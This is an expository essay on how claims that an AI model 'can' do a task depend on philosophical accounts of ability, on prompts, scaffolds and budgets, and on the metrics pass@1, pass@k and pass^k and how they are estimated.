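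Jaster's view makes it hard to explain why "He can't hit the bull on this throw, but he will" sounds absurd, since both halves could be true if his success rate is too low. Jaster could perhaps reply that mentioning the coming hit changes which situations are relevant, but then a single success would count for more than the view seems meant to allow.

### Does ability require control?

Many of these theories assume that being able to do something means having it under your control. Mandelkern and colleagues described "I can" as a kind of guarantee. Mandelkern has since argued that ability does not require control, and that Success is valid for specific abilities after all, at least when the person was trying.

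The argument relies on judgements about chances. Suppose Susie now hits the bullseye about once in 1,000 throws, and she will throw a dart at 3 pm. What is the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye then? The obvious answer is 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, because we already know that Susie has no real control over where her dart lands. If ability required only that a hit be possible, it should be close to 100%.

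People who answer 0.1% might be giving the chance that she will hit it. Mandelkern tests this with an example in which the chance that someone will succeed differs from the chance that she can. Ginger makes 10% of her free throws, and there is a 20% chance that her coach will send her on to take one. The chance that she will make a free throw is therefore 2%. But if the coach asks an assistant how likely Ginger is to be able to make one, the answer is 10%, the chance that she would succeed if she tried. In such cases, the chance that a person can do something is never lower than the chance that she tries and succeeds. We should expect this if success entails ability, since a statement can't be more probable than one it entails.

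On this view, each time Kenny had to write "seize", there was a 50% chance that he could spell it correctly. We would be too unsure to say that he could, but our uncertainty would not make the claim false.

Mandelkern admits that the act conditional analysis does not fit every such judgement. Suppose that one of ten buttons turns on an autopilot and Jim does not know which. The chance that he can turn it on seems to be either 10%, because he has one guess, or 100%, because he can certainly press the right button. If we group his options into pairs, such as "press one or two", the analysis gives 50%, which nobody seems to find natural. The judgements come from Mandelkern's intuitions, some informal polling and a few speakers of Hindi and French, so a proper survey might give different results.

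Even if Mandelkern is right, the principle establishes less than it first seemed to. A bullseye shows that Susie was able to hit the bullseye on that throw, but the chance that she will be able to hit it on the next is still 0.1%.

### One success, a high rate or a threshold

Suppose that the hopeless player, who also hits the bull once in 1,000 throws, tries to hit it and does. The theories differ over whether he was able to, and so over what evidence would establish a specific ability:

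| Theory | "He can hit it", before the throw | "He was able to hit it", after the hit | What would establish the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential analysis | true | true | One success, or any other proof that a hit was possible |
| Universal analysis | false | false | Success in every relevant situation |
| Simple conditional analysis | not clearly true | true | One success at what he was trying to do |
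| Act conditional analysis | not clearly true | true | One success, even if he was trying to do something else |
| Boylan's account | indeterminate | true | Before the throw, a method that is sure to work; afterwards, one success |
| Santorio's causal account | neither true nor false | neither, unless it means "managed to" | A very high success rate in good conditions |
| Jaster's success view | false | false | A success rate above a threshold set by context |

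For a generic ability, the rate matters on any of these theories, but one success can still be strong evidence of a high rate. Suppose half the customers in a pub hit the bull on one throw in two, and the rest on one in 1,000. If a stranger hits it with her first dart, the chance that she is one of the good players rises from 50% to 99.8%. If only one customer in 1,000 is good, it rises to about 33%. Both figures assume we know it was her first dart. If we know only that she hit the bull at some point in the evening, we also need to know how many times she threw.

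## Which prompts, tools and effort the claim allows

A model's success rate on a task depends on the setting, which includes the prompt, the token budget, and the scaffold (or harness), the software that gives the model its tools and returns their results. People who say that a model can do something rarely name the setting. They usually mean that the model does it in at least one setting. Researchers call the search for such settings elicitation.

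"There is some setting in which" is a quantifier, and it normally takes scope over both tasks and attempts. The claim then means that the tester could choose one setting and keep it fixed while the model succeeds on task after task. But listeners can also take the claim to allow a new setting for each task, or even for each attempt.

### One setting for all the tasks, or one for each

Suppose a model has two tasks. One is an arithmetic word problem. The other is to convert a date into a form that a program can read, and the program rejects any extra text. The tester has two prompts, with these success probabilities:

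| Prompt | Word problem | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Reason step by step" | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| "Reply with the answer only" | 0.20 | 0.95 |

"With the right prompt, the model can do both tasks" is true if each task may have its own prompt, but false if both must use the same one. The average success probability is 0.95 with the better prompt for each task and 0.575 with either prompt alone.

*More Programs or More Rolls?* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this gap. It is ½ (average of |Δ| − |average of Δ|), where Δ is the difference in success probability between two settings on a given task. In the example, Δ is 0.75 on one task and −0.75 on the other, so the gap is ½ (0.75 − 0) = 0.375. If one setting is better on every task, the gap is zero, however much its lead varies. For example, a setting with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60 is the right choice for both tasks if the alternative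 has 0.80 and 0.20.

A company that builds one prompt into a product needs it to work on all its customers' tasks, whereas a researcher with a single hard problem can tailor the prompt to it. The company could also use software that picks a prompt for each task, but this helps only if the task's text is enough to predict which prompt will work. Xu and colleagues trained such a selector to choose between programs that call a model in different ways, and on mathematics problems it did no better than always using the same program.

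Gains from extra attempts can easily be mistaken for gains from better settings. If a tester tries 100 prompts once each, and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 99.4%, even though none of the prompts is any good. Xu and colleagues measured this effect by running nine identical copies of one program three times each on 386 problems. Choosing the most successful copy for each problem afterwards beat the best single copy by 2.16 percentage points. They also tested eight different programs written by AI models. There were 100 problems on which at least one of these programs did worse than the simple baseline in all three runs, but only one problem on which any program did better in all three.

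In *HELIX* (2026), the best of 65 scaffolds solved 52 of 100 tasks, while 79 were each solved by at least one scaffold. Each scaffold attempted each task once, so some of the 27 extra tasks may have been solved because they were attempted 65 times, not because another scaffold suited them better.

### Harding and Sharadin's analysis

Harding and Sharadin think that people in machine learning mostly rely, without saying so, on an account of ability that the two call the orthodox analysis. Under this analysis, a model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X across queries. A query is one instance of X, so if X is adding two-digit numbers, each pair of numbers is a query. The same background conditions must work for all the queries.

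Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for an account of capabilities. The first is that the more reliably a model does X, the stronger the evidence that it can do X. They imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random with equal probability. Hardly any claims about its abilities are true, as with Schwarz's random translator of *War and Peace*.

An account of what a model can do must also separate competence from performance. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries still has that ability in bad light, and a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another.

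Finally, an account must not treat coincidental success as an ability. The man may have memorised which vases are genuine, or he may be picking out the most worn ones, which happen to be the forgeries. Harding and Sharadin's real example is BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as whether the sentences shared words, and did worse when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts failed.

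The orthodox analysis meets the requirements of reliability and competence, but it also counts coincidental successes. Suppose a user tells a model, "Whatever I ask, output 57", then asks for 23 + 34, and the model correctly outputs 57. Another user tells the model to answer every question with a random number between 50 and 60, asks for the same sum, and happens to get 57. Neither answer is evidence that the model can add.

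Harding and Sharadin apply to models the idea that people can do what they would do if they tried. They say a model is "trying" to do X when that aim best explains its output, a term they use for convenience without assuming that models have intentions. On their conditional analysis, a model is able to do X if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds, across queries, when it tries to do X.

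They also propose a behavioural test for trying. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the tester alters something that matters to X, and stays the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to output 57 will still do so when 23 becomes 24, and one choosing random numbers will probably change its answer when only the wording changes. The test does not require correct answers, so a model can try and fail.

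Their protocol for evaluating a model has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing X and generate many queries.
2. Choose several settings.
3. Run the model on every query in each setting.
4. Discard the outputs that fail a test for trying, which the tester has registered in advance.
5. Conclude that the model is able to do X if there is a setting in which it reliably succeeds on the queries that remain.

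The protocol matters most when models refuse requests. Suppose a model refuses 90 out of 100 requests for hate speech, attempts the other ten and succeeds at nine. It succeeds on 9% of requests but 90% of attempts, so it counts as having the ability under this account. Harding and Sharadin think safety training mostly works by making models try less often. They warn that the evidence is weaker when few outputs survive step 4.

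### The model and its surroundings

Harding and Sharadin treat a language model as the function that scores possible next tokens. They count everything else as background conditions, including the sampling method, a company's hidden instructions, content filters and tools. They regard this boundary as largely a convention, and suggest that it makes sense to treat something as part of the model if it stays fixed across all evaluations of that model. Under this rule, a code interpreter would become part of the model if testers always provided one. Harding and Sharadin also suggest that a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model.

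*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division. Under this framework, evaluators define the system by its name, version and, where possible, architecture, and treat plugins, temperature and token limits as its "operational context".

Whether a claim is true can depend on what counts as part of the system. If a perfect filter blocked all the hate speech that a model wrote, Harding and Sharadin would say that the model could still produce it but that the model and filter together could not. Conversely, a system may be able to do something that its model can't do alone. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a model may be able to perform each step of a scaffold's procedure but unable to represent the computation that the steps perform together. When a scaffold solves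 a problem by calling a model 500 times, "the model can solve it" is true if the scaffold counts as part of the setting, but it would mislead someone who pictures the model answering in a single reply.

### When the setting supplies the answer

The conditional analysis sets no threshold for "reliably", so two testers could follow the protocol, get the same 70% success rate, and disagree about whether the model can do the task.

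Whether a model is trying is harder to test than the addition example suggests. Harding and Sharadin point out that in tasks such as translation, any change to the input may matter. They also accept that behaviour alone can't show which aim best explains an output, and that testers may need to look inside the model.

The behavioural test may also discard genuine mistakes. Suppose a model adds long numbers correctly 60% of the time and otherwise makes a random slip, independently on each attempt. The tester asks for every sum in two wordings and keeps only those where the answers match. Both answers are correct for 36% of the sums, and two random slips hardly ever match, so the test removes nearly all the errors and the measured success rate rises from 60% to almost 100%. A tester could avoid this by running each wording many times and comparing how often each answer comes up.

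The search over prompts causes a different problem, because a claim that "there is some prompt" that works may require little of the model if the user supplies the whole method. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that there is a single transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt contains a program in a simple code, which the transformer carries out step by step. Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer for the proof and assumed exact arithmetic, so the theorem doesn't show what trained models can do.

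Harding and Sharadin say that their condition about trying rules out contrived prompts. It does rule out a prompt that contains the answer, because the output would stay the same when the question changed. But a prompt that contained a complete method for addition would pass. Perhaps it should, since a cook who needs a recipe can still make the dish. The claim should then state that the prompt included the method.

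The definition of a prompting strategy as any function from queries to inputs is very broad, because such a function may give every query its own prompt. "One strategy works for all the tasks" would then be no stronger than "each task has a prompt that works". To keep the two claims distinct, we have to restrict the strategies, for example to templates that the tester fixes before seeing the tasks.

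Researchers who study whether models have memorised texts face a similar problem, because a long enough prompt can contain the text itself. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) proposes counting a text as memorised if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model reproduce it exactly. But *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that prompts found this way often include words from the text, so limiting the prompt's length may not fully solve the problem.

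Tools can also supply the answer. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents access to the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network, though a customer whose bug already had a published fix might have been satisfied with the result.

### How much scaffolds and budgets change scores

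Published scores for the same model can differ widely between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The effect may be smaller for stronger models. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), gives a range of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o and a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together.

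Most comparisons of scaffolds use one run per scaffold, so they can't separate the scaffold's effect from ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the 12 differences between scaffolds were within five percentage points. But the scaffold OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by eight to nine points with one Qwen model, and led one of them by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

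The choice of scaffold can affect how many tokens a model uses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. A claim that the model can solve a task "within two million tokens" might therefore be true in only one of them.

Larger budgets help a great deal on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models far more tokens than usual:

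| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics, 12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

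The gains on the command-line and software tasks were small partly because the token budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on such tasks by about 25%. On its hacking tasks, the best models' 80% success rate held for tasks that take a human roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours with 50 million.

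The models in McFadyen and colleagues' study could also submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Users who don't already know the answer can't give such feedback, so they may not be able to use the setting in which a model performs best.

Models also differ in how much they gain from extra effort. *Claw-Eval* (2026) measured the share of tasks each model completed in all three attempts. Moving from a low to a high reasoning budget raised that share from 32.3% to 55.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 57.8% to 60.2% for GPT-5.4. Harding and Sharadin would compare the models using the settings that suit each best. McFadyen and colleagues prefer to compare models at matched budgets over a wide range, and describe their own results as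 a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit.

### Average setting or best setting

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is evidence of capability only if we have a theory of what capability is. Most evaluations implicitly use classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages to zero. Jo and Wilson think this fits models badly, because wording, sampling settings and context shift their results systematically. Repeating a test doesn't remove these shifts, so a tester who ran the "answer only" prompt on the word problem 1,000 times would get a precise estimate of 0.20 for that prompt but learn nothing about the other one.

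Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of wording average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question, so a model's true score is its average over those wordings. If the two prompts in the earlier example were the only natural ones and equally common, the model's true score would be 0.575 on each task. If we instead measured what it can do with the best prompt for each task, its score would be 0.95.

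The same results can imply different abilities under other theories. Item response theory accounts for how hard the questions are. Under it, one Qwen model received a lower ability score on one set of questions than on another, despite equal accuracy, because the first set was easier. Some theories break capability down into skills and allow for "slips", where a model has the skills but gets the answer wrong, and "guesses", where it lacks them but gets the answer right. These correspond roughly to Harding and Sharadin's failures of performance and successes by coincidence.

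A model's score for one skill also depends on which other skills the analysis includes. Jo and Wilson tested seven models on tasks that included recommending films, which they first treated as a test of social reasoning. When they added world knowledge as a separate skill, the analysis attributed some of the poor recommendations to a lack of knowledge, and the social reasoning scores rose markedly even though the models' answers had not changed.

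One objection is that engineers often use benchmarks only to check whether a change has helped, and a simple average is good enough for that. Jo and Wilson reply that even these engineers make assumptions about which variation is noise, and that other people reuse their scores to make broader claims. Someone who reads an average score as the best a model can do may be badly wrong.

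## Counting over attempts: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Even with the setting fixed, a claim that a model can do a task leaves open how many attempts it may have and how many of them must succeed. Researchers mostly use three measures, which settle this in different ways. With p again standing for the success probability of one attempt, they are:

| Measure | Meaning for one task | Formula | Reading of "the model can do it" |
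|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | The chance that a single attempt succeeds | p | A typical attempt succeeds |
| pass@k | The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)^k | Some attempt out of k succeeds |
| pass^k | The chance that all k attempts succeed | p^k | Every attempt out of k succeeds |

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k, and all k succeed with probability p^k, which is pass^k. A task with p = 0.5 has a pass@3 of 0.875 and a pass^3 of 0.125. For a whole benchmark, testers calculate the measure for each task and then average over tasks.

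Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) popularized pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, where they tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k for customer service agents in *τ-bench*. They argue that pass@k suits tasks such as programming, where extra attempts help find a solution and tests can identify one that works. A company that serves millions of customers, they argue, needs an agent that succeeds every time. In their simulated shop, GPT-4o completed about 61% of tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

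These measures fix the quantifier over attempts but not what score is high enough, so people can still disagree about whether a pass@5 of 60% means that a model "can" do the tasks. A model can also have a pass@5 of 100% without ever solving all the tasks in one round of attempts.

The value of k matters as much as the choice of measure. A model with p = 0.9 on every task has a pass^3 of 73% and a pass^20 of 12%. The best temperature can also change with k. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models had its best pass@1 at 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8, because higher temperatures make the attempts more varied and only one has to succeed for pass@k. If a tester tunes the temperature for each measure, the two scores come from the same model at different temperatures.

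### Estimating the measures from a limited number of attempts

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and report the share of tasks with at least one success, but the result varies a lot when the test is repeated. Chen and colleagues instead make 200 attempts per task, for values of k up to 100, and calculate the average chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, would include at least one success.

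Suppose that c of n attempts at a task succeed. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Of these choices, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. The estimates for the task are therefore:

- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The second formula comes from Yao and colleagues. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they would be right on average over many repeats of the whole test. Any k attempts chosen before looking at the results are independent, so they all succeed with probability p^k. This is true of every possible choice of k attempts, so the share of choices that contain only successes is also p^k on average. The argument for pass@k is the same, with failures in place of successes.

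Each of the four tasks from the start had five attempts, which gives ten possible pairs of attempts per task. Task B had three successes and two failures, so one pair contains only failures and three pairs contain only successes. Its pass@2 is therefore 0.9 and its pass^2 is 0.3.

| Task | Successful attempts | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
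| C | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.325 |

Replacing p with the observed success rate, c/n, in the original formulas gives biased estimates. For the four tasks, it gives a pass@2 of 0.55, which is lower than the unbiased estimate, and a pass^2 of 0.35, which is higher. The bias arises because the substitution is equivalent to drawing k attempts with replacement, so the same attempt can be drawn twice. A repeated attempt always has the same result, so the draws agree more often than fresh attempts would.

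If a task has p = 0.5 and a tester makes two attempts, the true pass^2 is 0.25. The tester sees two successes with probability 0.25, one success with probability 0.5 and none with probability 0.25. For these results, the shortcut estimates pass^2 as 1, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.375 when weighted by their probabilities. The unbiased formula gives 1, 0 and 0, for a weighted average of 0.25. For pass@2, the shortcut averages 0.625, while the true value is 0.75.

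Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, attribute the upward bias in pass^k to the curve p^k, which gets steeper as p rises, so an overestimate of p adds more to p^k than an equal underestimate takes away. For pass@k, Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut still has a small error when n is more than five times k. A laboratory that used the shortcut could therefore raise its pass@k score just by making more attempts with the same model.

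Applying the formulas to a benchmark's average success rate also gives wrong results, because some tasks are much easier than others. The tester has to calculate each task's value before averaging. For the four tasks, the average of 0.45 would give a pass@2 of about 0.70 and a pass^2 of about 0.20. GPT-4o's 61% in the simulated shop would give a pass^8 of 2% instead of 25%.

Finally, an unbiased estimate of pass@k requires at least k attempts per task (n ≥ k). A pass@20 figure estimated from five attempts per task therefore relies on extra assumptions about p.

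### Unit tests are not attempts

The formula for pass@k works only if n is the number of independent attempts. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Pass@k* that current software for scoring coding agents sometimes sets n to the number of unit tests (small automatic checks) it runs on a single program, and c to the number that the program passes.

They compare two programs that each pass 40% of their tests. One passes four tests out of ten, which the misused formula turns into a "pass@5" of 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 0.976. The other passes two out of five, so any choice of five tests includes a success and it scores 1. Both programs are broken, and their scores differ only because one has more tests.

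The misused formula gives the chance that a program passes at least one of five tests chosen at random, but a program solves its task only if it passes every test. On simulated data with eight attempts per task, Jiang and colleagues found that the misused formula gave three imaginary agents scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct one gave 0.00 to 0.12. These experiments show how much the mistake can inflate scores, but not how many published scores contain it. In a small trial with real software problems, an agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one problem out of five.

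Jiang and colleagues call the correct version "reliability@k", which may cause new confusion because most people would expect a measure of reliability to behave like pass^k. Reliability@k is still the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so it rises with k.

### One benchmark, three rankings

The choice of measure can change which model looks best. In August 2026, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, introduced Thinkingbox, a test of office work with 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consultancy. An agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses software tools to change the company's records, for example to refund part of an order. It succeeds only if the final records are exactly right, with no missing or extra changes, and 30 of the tasks also have a check on the agent's last message. Li and colleagues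 gave each model 20 attempts at every task. These are six of their 18 models:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as published | Tasks completed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) |
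| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 (7.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 56.21% | 15.53% | 70 (13.8%) |

Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 of all 18 models. It completed 476 of the 507 tasks at least once in 20 attempts, while Claude Opus 5 completed 401. But Claude Opus 5 completed 241 tasks on every attempt, and Kimi-K3 completed only 68. Kimi-K3 can therefore do more of the tasks than any other model if "can do these tasks" means that some attempt succeeds, but Claude Opus 5 can do over three times as many as Kimi-K3 if it means that every attempt succeeds. GPT-6 Astra's rank also depends on the measure, coming fifth on pass@1, second on pass^20 and eleventh on pass@20.

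The published pass^20 figures mostly come from the biased shortcut, (c/n)^k, which Li and colleagues chose deliberately. When n and k are both 20, the unbiased formula gives a task 1 if all 20 attempts succeed and 0 otherwise, while the shortcut gives 0.36 for 19 successes. But the shortcut raises Kimi-K3's score from 13.4% to 17.6%, putting it ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded on all 20 attempts for two more tasks than Kimi-K3 did. Claude Opus 5's published figure equals the share of tasks it completed 20 times out of 20, so it presumably comes from the unbiased formula, which would put the model at a slight disadvantage against those scored with the shortcut. With a smaller k, the unbiased formula also gives partial credit. At k = 5, it gives 0.75 for 19 successes out of 20.

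Scores also fall noticeably at much lower values of k. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents three attempts at each of 284 tasks, such as writing tests or reorganising a program. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex software, succeeded on 43.5% of attempts but completed only 29.2% of the tasks all three times. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, the figures were 31.6% and 14.4%.

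### Recognising a correct answer

A user who runs a model k times can expect the success rate that pass@k measures only if they can tell which attempts succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k attempts. In their experiments, Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when they used the tests to choose the program, but only 44.5% when they chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token. Most of the gain from extra attempts therefore depended on having the tests.

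When there is no oracle, people use other methods to turn several attempts into one answer. One is majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. This can do better than a single attempt, but it fails if the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, the same wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 20%. Its pass@20 is 99.9%, but majority voting will usually return the common wrong answer, and more attempts make this more likely.

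In best-of-N, a scoring program rates N attempts and returns the one with the highest score. The result depends on how well the program separates right answers from wrong ones, especially when right answers are rare. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the model will almost certainly succeed at least once. But the checker will accept about ten right answers and about ten wrong ones, so a user who picks one of them at random will be right only about half the time.

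Recognising a success is not enough if a failed attempt does harm. Thinkingbox restores the company's records before each attempt, but a real company can't always take back a refund sent to the wrong person. Failures may also be hard to notice. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed records and then finished normally, and in 67%, the last tool response also contained no error message. For work like this, a high pass@20 has little practical value, and a buyer should look at pass@1 and pass^k.

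Software tests or a proof checker can bring the user's results close to pass@k, but the user still has to pay for k attempts. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply when a model sees the result of its previous attempt, as in the AISI experiments where models resubmitted answers after feedback.

### When k becomes very large

Researchers sometimes use pass@k to find out whether a model can solve a problem at all, regardless of whether anyone could use the answer. A large k gives the model every chance to do so, but it also raises the score of a model that rarely succeeds. If the success probability is 0.001 per attempt, pass@1000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63. As k grows, pass@k approaches 1 for every task the model has any chance of solving, so in the limit "some attempt succeeds" means only that success is possible. Pass^k approaches 0 if there is any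 chance of failure.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept that with an astronomically large k, even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution. Harding and Sharadin's UNIFORM would then count as able to do mathematics. Yue and colleagues reply that they use practical values of k, such as 128 or 1,024. This rules out success by random text, but not by guessing among a few answers. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question has a pass@10 of 94%.

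One way to check for lucky guesses is to read the solutions. Yue and colleagues did this for school mathematics problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt with the right answer also had correct reasoning. On a harder set of competition problems, the figure was five out of six, excluding one unclear case. Lucky guesses therefore explain few of the rare successes in this sample, but reading solutions by hand is slow. In programming, a good set of tests serves the same purpose, because a program is very unlikely to pass them all by luck.

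Another remedy is to set a minimum for p. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) counts a question as within a model's capability only if p is above a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds. It treats a model as incapable of a task if p is below about 0.023, the task as "feasible" if p is at least 0.125 (one success in eight attempts on average), and anything in between as transitional.

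The choice of threshold can determine whether a task counts as within a model's capability. Kim and colleagues used a threshold of 0.012 in their experiments, while Wang and colleagues use 0.125, so a task with p = 0.02 would meet the first threshold but not the second. Wang and colleagues regard 0.125 as a sign of reliable solvability, but at that level there is a 34% chance that all eight attempts fail. They also intend the threshold to exclude lucky guesses, but guessing among four options gives p = 0.25. Still, a stated minimum has an advantage over pass@k with a large k, because extra attempts make the estimate of p more precise without making the claim easier to satisfy.

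### Can training take a model beyond its "reasoning boundary"?

The choice of k is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models to reason. A model attempts many problems, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful responses more likely. This clearly raises pass@1, but people disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more often.

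Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better at small k, but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. They treat pass@k at large k as the boundary of a model's reasoning ability, and conclude that the training did not expand this boundary and often narrowed it. They also found that the original models gave the trained models' solutions a reasonably high probability, which suggests that those solutions were already available before the training.

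An example with one easy task and one hard task shows how the curves can cross:

| | p on the easy task | p on the hard task | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| After training | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models. They took 500 mathematics problems and collected 256 responses to each. Of the problems that a model had solved between 65 and 128 times before training, it solved 83% in more than half of its responses afterwards. Of those it had solved between one and four times, 17% were never solved afterwards. They attribute this to training making only a few attempts at each problem, for example eight. If all of them fail, the problem doesn't influence training, while easier problems keep changing the model, sometimes making it worse at the hard problem.

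But Kim and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning produced better responses than the original model could give, even though it didn't increase the number of problems with at least one success. When they trained the original model on its own correct answers, its score on new problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%, compared with 74.2% when they used correct answers from the model that had been through reinforcement learning.

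The same pattern appears in newer models that work as agents. Milletarì and Kundu studied a version of Qwen3.8-27B trained on rewards from Thinkingbox. Its pass@1 was nine points higher than the original's and it completed tasks more consistently, but the two models showed no statistically significant difference in pass@5 or pass@20. They warn that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model and is not a limit on what it might achieve after training. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, treat the original model's pass@256 as an upper bound when they rate training methods.

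*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts pass@k at large k as the test and agrees that the standard method can't learn from problems on which every attempt fails. It argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of training problems, can overcome this obstacle. It counts the boundary as moved if the model solves previously unsolved problems within the same large number of attempts.

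Wang and colleagues argue that even ordinary reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because small improvements multiply. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.3, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability of solving the problem rises to 0.168, above their threshold for a feasible task. To test this, they trained models only on single operations in invented systems of algebra, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Success rates on these problems followed the product of the success rates on the steps fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

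The two sides disagree more about what to call the effect of training than about the effect itself. With p = 0.0024, the untrained model in this example has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Training has given the model a new ability by Wang and colleagues' thresholds, but by pass@1024, which Yue and colleagues sometimes use, it could most likely solve the problem before training. Either way, its success rate rose from about one in 400 attempts to about one in six.

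## Reliability on each task behind an average score

Suppose that two models both have a pass@1 of 50% on the same benchmark. An all-or-nothing model solves half the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest. A coin-flip model has a success probability of 0.5 on every task. With ten attempts per task, their scores come apart:

| | All-or-nothing model | Coin-flip model |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability per task | 1 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.5 on every task |
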